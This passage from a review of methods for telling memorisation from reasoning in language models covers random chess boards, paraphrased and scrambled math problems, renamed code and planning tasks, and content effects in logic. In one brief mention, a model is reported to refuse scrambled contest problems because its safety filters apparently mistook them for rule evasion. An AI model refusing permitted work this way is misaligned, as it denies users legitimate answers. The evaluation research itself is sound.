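Another problem is that the FEN string for a common opening probably breaks into tokens the model has often seen together, while the string for a random board may break into odd fragments. The model could then misread the board before it starts choosing a move. Pleiss and colleagues reply that a model with general ability should cope with an unfamiliar string. But a test of chess ability isn't meant to measure how well the model reads FEN, and a person who plays well might also misread it.

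In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) made chess boards look less familiar without making them harder. They asked six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate positions without pawns before and after rotating the board by 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces that can move in just one direction, so without them the rotated position has the same value as the original. Castling could make a slight difference in some pairs, so they removed any pair whose Stockfish ratings differed too much. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within 300 centipawns, a generous margin of three pawns, for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated board as illegal.

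Difficulty cannot explain this result, but notation still could, because rotating a board also produces an unusual FEN string. Hu and colleagues also tested notation by describing positions in plain words that gave the same information. In that test and three others, every model commonly gave evaluations more than 300 centipawns apart. Some of that may be ordinary variation between replies, but it suggests that a tester should present each board in at least two formats before attributing errors to the model's chess ability.

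Nobody has given Pleiss and colleagues' positions to human players. Holding and Reynolds had people choose moves on random boards, but they were interested in whether the moves were good, not whether they were legal. Reingold and Sheridan's participants saw unfamiliar letters in a simplified task, which is quite different from finding a legal move on a full board of scattered pieces. People would probably make few illegal moves with a real board and plenty of time, but they might make many more with only a FEN string.

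### Programs trained only on chess

Researchers who train their own chess model know exactly which positions it has seen. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million online games. The largest reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games, without searching ahead. They argue that memorisation cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a board that was not in the training data.

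That rules out stored positions, but the new boards still come from ordinary games and may be very familiar. Ruoss and colleagues also tested their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The model's rating fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539, a 515-point gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about 5% of the points. Wu and colleagues made a smaller change, swapping only the knights and bishops.

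The drop may overstate the loss of skill, because the two ratings come from different games against different opponents. Most of those opponents were other chess programs, and a program that searches through possible moves loses little skill when the starting position changes. The larger models might also have done better on Chess960, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test them on it.

For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) took the same collection of games and removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They trained a 270-million-parameter model on the rest, so they could test it on kinds of board they knew it had never seen. The model was free to choose illegal moves.

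| Type of board | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed types of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model kept to the rules much better than it kept finding good moves. On the boards full of knights, it probably chose little better than chance, since White has dozens of possible moves, yet nine out of ten of its moves were legal. (Matching Stockfish is a harsh test on starting positions, where several moves are about equally good.)

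This only appears to contradict Pleiss and colleagues, whose models broke the rules more often as boards became stranger. White can never be in check on the knight boards, because Black has only a king, so the fair comparison is with random boards that have no check. On those boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made about 99% legal moves, a higher rate than the chess model's, while GPT-4o made only 48%. GPT-5 and the chess model also made similar mistakes. Both seem able to move the pieces correctly but sometimes fail to account for whether a move leaves their own king in check. On the puzzles of the removed types, all four of the chess model's illegal moves used a piece that was shielding its own king from attack.

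Mészáros and colleagues also had their model play full games against the same five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, which suggests a loss of about 180 rating points. This comparison is better than one between online ratings because the opponents stayed the same. The full effect of a shuffled start may be larger, since full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides and had time to move the pieces to more normal squares. Online, the model's ratings were almost equal, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, but many more of its Chess960 opponents were human. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised openings and so play less well in Chess960.

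A model trained on less material can fail even to follow the rules. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model and tested them on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while the one trained on 54,681 positions from full games between chess programs did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the type of position, but the second version also had less than 1% as many positions to learn from. The result is still consistent with that of Mészáros and colleagues, whose model was trained on half a billion positions and carried the rules over well. A model may need very broad training to learn rules that hold on boards it has never seen.

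### Newer models

No one seems to have published results for these positions, or similarly unusual ones, on a model from the second half of 2026. *Game Arena* (2026) was published in September, but it covers ten models that were available in February, and they played full games against each other. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with an internal rating of 1325, while GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The weaker models fell steadily further behind as games went on. This could be because the positions became less familiar or because small mistakes added up, and full games cannot distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* uses 100 positions that the research group generated itself and that appear nowhere else. This prevents contamination, but a new puzzle can still contain a very familiar pattern.

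The older results may not reflect how current models perform. Pleiss and colleagues support their view that language models generalise poorly by noting that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, remains largely unsolved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on it. A high score there does not guarantee good moves on a random chessboard, but GPT-5's rate of 12.4% illegal moves comes from a model that is now old, tested at a moderate setting. A rerun would take only 1,500 short prompts per model. It would be most informative with high reasoning effort, no tight limit on reply length, and separate results for boards in check.

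## Changing wording, order and format

The random chessboards were harder as well as less familiar than ordinary ones. Surface changes are meant to make a problem less familiar without making it harder, by altering how it looks but not its logic. Common changes include paraphrasing the text, reordering the facts, shuffling the answer options, changing the layout and adding irrelevant text.

### Making a change and checking it

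Suppose the original problem is "Maya has 24 stickers. She gives a third of them to Ben and then buys 12 more. How many does she have now?" Maya gives away 8, keeps 16 and ends up with 28. A tester might try three changes:

- **Paraphrase:** "Out of her collection of 24 stickers, Maya hands one third to Ben. Later she buys another 12. How many stickers does she end up with?" The answer is still 28.
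- **Irrelevant text:** "Maya has 24 stickers and her brother has 15 marbles. She gives a third of her stickers to Ben and then buys 12 more. How many stickers does she have now?" The answer is still 28, but only because the tester replaced "them" with "her stickers".
- **New order:** "Maya has 24 stickers. She buys 12 more and gives a third of them to Ben. How many does she have now?" The answer is now 24 if "them" means all 36 stickers, or 32 if it means the 12 new ones.

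In the third version, the tester meant to reorder the text but also reordered the events. With the old answer key, both sensible answers count as wrong, and only a model that recites 28 gets credit. It would have been safer to move the question to the front and leave the events in sequence.

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can show that a model has memorised the letter of the right answer, but not that it has memorised the answer itself, such as "28". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that five of six models recalled both questions and answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, word for word or nearly so. When the options are shuffled, one such as "none of the above" has to stay last, and the right answer should appear equally often in each position in case a model favours one letter.

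Many testers use a language model to write the variants, which often contain errors. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three earlier automatic methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Depending on the method and benchmark, about 5% to 20% of the rewritten problems had a wrong reference answer. For one method, meant to change the wording but keep the calculation, 19% of the reference answers on MATH were wrong, so a perfect solver would appear to lose 19 points on that set.

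Zhou and colleagues' own method translates each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and keeps the problem only if its answer has a valid proof. A language model still has to judge whether the Lean version matches the English one. The method produced a usable rewrite for only 59% of the MATH problems and failed more often on the harder ones, so the remaining set is easier than the original.

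Programming problems are easier to check. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) had people compare each rewritten contest problem with the original, then ran the full set of tests to confirm that programs that solved the original still passed.

Even a correct rewrite can change how hard a problem is. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' scores on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage, even the clean baseline models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from every other model's. After that correction, models deliberately trained on the test questions still showed a drop of about 19 points. Rewriting can also make problems easier. In *StoryCoder* (2026), retelling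 coding problems as stories raised the average share that models solved within five attempts, though only from 43.5% to 44.4% on one benchmark.

### Scrambled contest problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided rewriting errors by using only changes that a short program can reverse. They applied 13 of these to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 and confirmed with scripts that they could recover the original text:

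- **Word substitutions (3):** putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swapping words for their opposites with a glossary, or wrapping words in meaningless labels.
- **Mixing (3):** interleaving the problem with a second one, by line, by word or by character.
- **Reversal (3):** reversing the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- **Grids (4):** writing the text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across rows or columns.

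The prompt explained the rule wherever the model needed it, so the model did not have to guess how to decode the text.

Averaged over the 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The other five models, which were *open-weight* (anyone can download and run them), lost up to 54% on average. All the models did fairly well on the word substitutions. The open-weight ones did worst when a change broke words into separate characters, and two of them got nothing right on the zigzag grid or on problems mixed character by character.

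These numbers do not show that open-weight models in general are fragile. The five tested had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, so they were probably much smaller than the commercial models. Golikov and colleagues also counted any reply that reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens as wrong. On text written around a rectangle, the smallest model used 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from late 2026.

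### Refusals and failures to decode

A refusal is almost no evidence of whether a model can do the mathematics, but it matters to someone who needs an answer, so a tester should report refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 scrambled problems and solves 45 of the rest. It has solved 45% of all the problems and 90% of those it tried. The 90% may overstate its ability if it refused the most heavily scrambled problems, or the hardest ones. To check whether it refused the hardest ones, the tester can compare the 90% with the model's score on the original versions of the 50 problems it tried.

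Failure to decode the text is harder to classify. A model has to recover the problem and then solve it, so

share correct = share decoded × share of decoded problems solved

Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that decodes 60% of the problems and solves 90% of those gets 54%, and so does a model that decodes 90% and solves 60% of those. Only the second is weak at mathematics. Golikov and colleagues scored the final answer, so their scores don't distinguish between these two cases. A tester could also ask for the decoded text and use a program to compare it with the original.

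Reading a zigzag cipher is a side demand, since being good at mathematics doesn't require it, so a failure on the zigzag grid mostly doesn't count against competence at word problems. A failure on the sticker paraphrase does, because reading ordinary language is part of solving a word problem.

Decoding might also make a model reason less well afterwards, even if it recovers the text perfectly. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unscrambled problems into one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on a problem when it came after others. A long stretch of decoding may have the same effect.

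### Milder changes at graded strengths

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested changes more ordinary than zigzag text, at five strengths. She started with the 100 GSM8K problems on which the GSM-Symbolic benchmark bases its templates. A language model wrote the variants, and automatic checks rejected 21% of them, for example because a number had changed.

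The table gives accuracy on the five kinds of surface change, with more weight on variants whose text changed more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
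| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background text | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |

Paraphrasing lowered every model's score by only a few points. The two strongest models' scores barely changed under any of the modifications in the table, while each of the other models had its own weakness. GPT-4o mini scored much lower when the problem included irrelevant sentences, but the weaker Phi-4-mini did not. A single average over all the modifications would hide these differences.

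Grading the changes by severity also shows how early a model starts to fail. Golsefid defined a *collapse point* as the mildest level at which a model falls below 80% of its score on unchanged problems. GPT-4o mini reached it at the first level of irrelevant text, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of noise. No model reached it on paraphrases or layout changes.

The levels depend mostly on how many characters changed, which is easy to compute but a poor guide to how much a change matters. Moving a long sentence to the top changes many characters and may make no difference, while changing "gives" to "gets" changes only a few and can reverse the problem's meaning. Golsefid's overall results also include contradictory instructions and unanswerable questions, which require the model to do more than cope with new wording. The fall in o4-mini's overall accuracy from 98% to 65% at the highest level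 therefore does not measure its sensitivity to wording.

Older models seem to have been much more sensitive. According to Golsefid's review, Sclar and colleagues (2024) shifted accuracy on one task by up to 76 points by changing only the formatting, and *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a drop of more than 30% when the premises of a deduction were reordered. Her own four models are from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may be even less sensitive. Testers can also average over many formats. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) presents each question about a table in 35 ways, so a model that has memorised one of them and fails the rest scores only about 3% on that question.

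### Pairing a paraphrase with a real change

A model that gives the same answer after a question is paraphrased may understand the problem, or it may still recognise it and recall the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to separate these explanations by editing the same question in two ways. They paraphrased it, which should not change the answer, and separately changed a single number, which should. A model that repeats the old answer after the number changes has probably recalled it.

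They used grade-school problems in 11 languages and three open-weight models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each model and language they kept only the questions that it had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning, because those were the ones it was most likely to have memorised. The results for the largest model in English were:

| Edit | What counts | No written reasoning | With written reasoning |
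|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Right answer | 81% | 99% |
| One number changed | Old, now wrong answer | 32% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but worked out most of them. That seems right, and the true rate of recall is probably lower than these figures. About 10% of the number changes did not alter the answer, so repeating the original answer was correct. The models also had ten attempts at each question, and a single match counted as recall.

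The 81% for paraphrases is also hard to interpret. Some questions entered the test because of one lucky success in ten attempts, and the model might have failed them even with the original wording. Asking the original questions a second time would show how much of the loss comes from the paraphrase.

As with the snail puzzle, a model with a stored method would pass both halves of the test.

### Undoing the change

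The main weakness of surface changes is that a model can undo them. Golikov and colleagues' prompt told the models to reconstruct the original problem before solving it. A model that did so recovered the familiar wording and could then recall the answer if it had stored one. This is a realistic worry for AIME problems, given what Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.5's training data. GPT-5.4's small loss is good evidence that it could decode the text, but not that it worked out the answers.

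A model may connect a paraphrase with the original, even though no script can reverse the rewording. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models parts of each bug report in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, without any of the code. They then looked for details in the replies that the prompt had not contained. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests. Some of the other details, such as file names, could be good guesses by a model that knows the project. Yet when the researchers reworded the bug reports, two models scored exactly the same as before and a third lost two points.

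Xiao and Cheng's experiment shows a related limitation of comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions. Models trained on the paraphrases did slightly better on them than on the originals, so the comparison gave no sign of contamination. Their much lower scores on newly written questions of the same kind did reveal it. Xiao and Cheng also compared 47 public models from older families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and found that ranking them by paraphrased instead of original questions hardly changed the order (a correlation of 0.997). This suggests that memorised wording gave few of those models an advantage over the others, but it does not show how much familiarity with the questions they had in common.

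A tester can also check for recall by cutting a problem short. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes showing the model only part of a problem, such as the first 60%. If the model's continuation contains the right answer, this suggests that it has seen the problem before. Another option is to change a number in the problem and then scramble the text. If the model decodes the text but gives the answer to the original problem, it has recalled that answer from memory.

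### Rewritten Putnam problems

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students in North America. They made two kinds of variant. The first only renames the variables, using helpful names, unrelated nouns, misleading names (such as "surfacearea" for a volume) or strings of random letters (such as "mnbvcxza"). A program makes the replacements and rejects any name already in use, so the problem stays the same.

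The second keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting and the answer, for example by turning a buoy with two cones into a buoy with one. This is closer to giving the problem new numbers than to making a surface change. The table shows six of the models, from strongest to weakest.

| Model | Original | Random letters | New setting | Share of original score kept in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
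| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 46% |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the gap does not close as models get stronger. That is true in points, but stronger models, like the chess grandmasters, had more points to lose, and they kept a larger share of their original score. The top three of the 18 models kept 75% to 81% of their score in the new setting, while the eight that scored between 20% and 45% on the originals kept 47% to 70%. Among models that scored below 20%, the shares vary too much to show a trend.

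Much of the loss in the new setting also comes from harder problems. Hao and colleagues had another language model compare each pair without seeing any test results, and it judged 487 of the new versions harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it judged equally hard, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with about 10 on the full set. Renaming variables lowered scores by up to 2.0 points on the same problems. Adapting a proof to a new setting still seems harder for models than handling unfamiliar names, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

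A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better. On a sample of 100 problems, it lost about 12 points with random letters and 24 in the new setting. The sample is small, and the second comparison covers only the 76 problems for which both versions produced a usable answer and grade. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the weakness has gone away.

### Rewritten software projects

After rewording the bug reports, Chen and colleagues changed the software itself in three ways. They renamed files, functions and other parts of the project, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" everywhere. They reordered definitions within files, and they rewrote code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. After the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the working parts still worked and the bug was still there. The table gives the share of bugs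 that each model repaired.

| Model | Original | Reworded report | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |

New names lowered the scores of all three models the most. The strongest model lost the least, 6 points with all four changes, but it needed about 100 actions per task instead of 46. In one case, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 250 actions. With a lower limit, many of these longer attempts would probably have failed.

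To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, they tried all four on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% with or without the changes. This supports familiarity as the explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

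Other code benchmarks show smaller gaps. *RepoReasoner* (2026), which tests reasoning about whole software projects, reports that Qwen3-235B fell from 50.7% to 49.9% on rewritten tasks and DeepSeek-R1 from 58.5% to 57.2%. The paper attributes the drops to memorisation, but a change of about one point is weak evidence for that, especially as the rewriting also changed the inputs and outputs.

Stronger models do not necessarily recall less. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build programs from a specification and measures how many of the 12-token runs in their code also occur in the public original. More than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched on 30 tasks, and more than half of Claude Opus 5's on 25. Eight other models did not exceed half on any task. Common phrases can't explain the difference, since every model worked from the same specifications. A model that can reproduce this much of an original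 may also be good at recognising it under new wording, and its score would then stay stable because of recall rather than competence.

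## Replacing familiar content with invented content

Renaming a variable or moving a sentence doesn't change the subject of a problem, so a model's knowledge of that subject can still help it. A tester can remove this help by replacing the people, places and objects in the problem with invented ones. People reason worse about unfamiliar content, so a lower score after this change doesn't by itself show that the model had been recalling facts instead of reasoning.

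### Content effects in people

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides showed D, F, 3 and 7. He asked which cards they would turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule allows other letters to have a 3. Most people correctly choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics students and professional mathematicians solved an abstract version less than half the time.

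In an everyday version, each card stands for a person, with the person's drink on one side and their age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. Far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

Familiar content can also mislead. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Here are two invalid ones:

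- All nurses get tired. Some people who get tired drink coffee. Therefore some nurses drink coffee.
- All nurses get tired. Some people who get tired are toddlers. Therefore some nurses are toddlers.

Both fail because the tired people in the second premise need not include any nurses. But people are much more likely to accept the first, because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

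A *content effect* is the difference in accuracy between problems whose content supports the right answer and problems with the same logic whose content is arbitrary or suggests a wrong answer.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave them to people and to five language models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. On syllogisms, the people and all five models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity.

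On the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, the people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15% beat chance on everyday rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and had larger content effects, although for two of the five models the advantage of everyday rules was only marginally significant.

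People show content effects too, so a content effect alone does not show that a system cannot reason. The resemblance also does not show that models reason the way people do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Models may also have learned to expect believable conclusions because most text is believable.

A more informative test is whether a model's answers still follow the logic when an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the PaLM 2 models all had a content effect, but Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model were much less sensitive to logic and judged syllogisms mostly by whether the conclusion was believable. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models usually recognised valid arguments, though they also accepted too many invalid ones.

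*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later experiments that found the same bias in other models and in other kinds of logical inference. Some researchers now try to penalise it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition on syllogisms that combined accuracy and the content effect (CE) in a single score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

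A system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 points scores about 26 if both are measured in percentage points. Tossing a coin scores 50, because it has 50% accuracy and no content effect. Reporting accuracy separately for problems where belief helps and problems where it hurts would be better.

### Replacing content without losing information

False premises make a logic problem conflict with belief, whereas invented content is meant to take belief out of the problem. The tester keeps the relations and replaces the things they connect, so that "Oslo is north of Rome, and Rome is north of Cairo" becomes "Velm is north of Tarrow, and Tarrow is north of Osk". Anyone can still work out which of the three places is furthest south.

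The main risk is that replacing a word removes information the solver needs. Take the question "A farmer has 3 cows and 4 hens. How many legs do the animals have?" The answer is 20. If the cows become drobs and the hens become pells, nobody can answer, because the answer depends on knowing how many legs each animal has. The tester can repair the variant by adding that a drob has four legs and a pell has two. The original should then also state how many legs cows and hens have, or the two versions will differ in more than familiarity.

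In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions about each document and made ten invented versions of it by replacing names, dates and numbers.

A whole document needs many more checks than a word problem. If a report mentions 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates have to stay in order, and lifespans have to be realistic. The researchers searched the web to make sure the invented names did not exist, and they softened descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter" that would have pointed to the real person. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators had to correct almost half of them.

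### When the answer changes and when it stays the same

Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and a tunnel in 1967, and the invented version changes the years to 1921 and 1948. The answer to "How many years after the bridge did the tunnel open?" changes from 35 to 27, but the answer to "Which opened first?" is still the bridge. MemoReason has questions of both kinds about the same invented documents, so the text is equally unfamiliar for both. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, on questions that require reasoning. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

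| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8* | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0* | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5* | −4.2* |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8* | −6.0* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6* | +1.5 |

All nine models in the study performed significantly worse when the answer changed, but only the three marked in the right-hand column also performed significantly worse when the answer stayed the same.

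Most of the loss came when the model had to give an unfamiliar answer. If invented names simply made a document harder to reason about, performance should have fallen about equally on both kinds of question. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can answer a question about a real article from the text or from memory, so memory can make up for a mistake in reading or arithmetic. Answers that stay the same may depend less on stored facts, or may be easier to guess. The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups contain different questions.

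The loss also appeared on questions that only required the model to find an answer stated outright in the document. When that answer changed, accuracy fell by an average of 5.5 points across the nine models, compared with 7.2 points on the reasoning questions.

Tighidet and colleagues report that the "shortcut rate", which measures how often models ignored the invented document and gave the real-world answer, was only 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. They averaged this rate over all questions and counted a question with no errors as zero, so the share of errors that repeat the real-world answer can be higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published numbers are compatible with a share of about 2% to 19%. Even the highest figure supports their conclusion that most errors had some other cause.

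Mistakes in the test could also produce this pattern. If the formula for an answer is slightly wrong, it may still give the right result for the real numbers but a wrong one for the invented numbers. That would lower scores only where the answer changes, and by a similar amount for every model. All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, although their overall accuracy on invented documents ranged from 66% to 92%. An audit found and fixed problems in about 1.4% of the questions, so remaining mistakes probably explain only part of the loss. Giving both versions to human readers would help settle this.

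The researchers also counted how often each document's names occurred in the training data of Olmo 3 7B Think, which is public. Documents with more common names did not show a larger drop (r = −0.10, not significantly different from zero). Average name frequency is a crude measure of what a model remembers, but this is some evidence against the simplest account, in which more exposure to the names helps the model more.

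### Planning with meaningless names

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Valmeekam and colleagues created *Mystery Blocksworld* in 2023 by replacing the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. "Pick up" became "attack", and a block on top of another now "craves" it. The prompt still gives all the rules, so the solution is the same apart from the names.

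*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) summarises early results in which ordinary language models fell to almost zero accuracy on the disguised version, while the first models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, scored 20% to 30%. In the paper's own test on 300 four-block puzzles, disguising the puzzles lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 92% to 18%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 40% to 2%, and that of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 96% to 35%. QwQ-32B also wrote over four times more on the disguised puzzles than on the originals, averaging about 16,000 tokens.

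Across 15 sets of names for the same puzzles, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the names made sense together, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated. Misleading names therefore add wrong information as well as removing helpful information. The result of a test with only one set of names may depend more on those words than on the model's ability to plan.

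Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that as QwQ-32B worked on a puzzle, its internal encodings of the same action under different names became more alike. Inserting these later encodings near the start of new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. This is fairly direct evidence that the model was learning what each action does, whatever its name. The learning was only partial, since the model still solved about twice as many puzzles with ordinary names.

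Newer models do much better on renamed tasks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, including results they added for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

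| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised domain. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the boxes to push. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were the main reason for its high score, the drop should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise. Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently plan from the rules alone, at least on many tasks of this kind. The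 drop may partly reflect the limit on its reasoning, which it sometimes reached on disguised tasks.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual terms to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model never refused, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point. These two kinds of error are worth counting separately, because a malformed action may only mean that the model miswrote an unfamiliar name, while a forbidden one suggests that it lost track of the blocks.

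No one seems to have published results on disguised planning problems for the strongest models of late 2026. The older figures are a poor guide to how these models would perform, because the loss from disguising the problems shrank so quickly between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Linguistics puzzles in disguised spelling

In a linguistics olympiad, school students receive a few sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and must work out enough of its grammar to translate others. A language model may already be able to translate the language without the examples, as GPT-5 can with Welsh.

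In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage from 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems by deleting the names of the languages and replacing letters consistently throughout each problem. Random replacement could have destroyed the pattern the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The rule depends on sound qualities that the two vowels in each pair share, so the researchers could exchange whole pairs but not split them.

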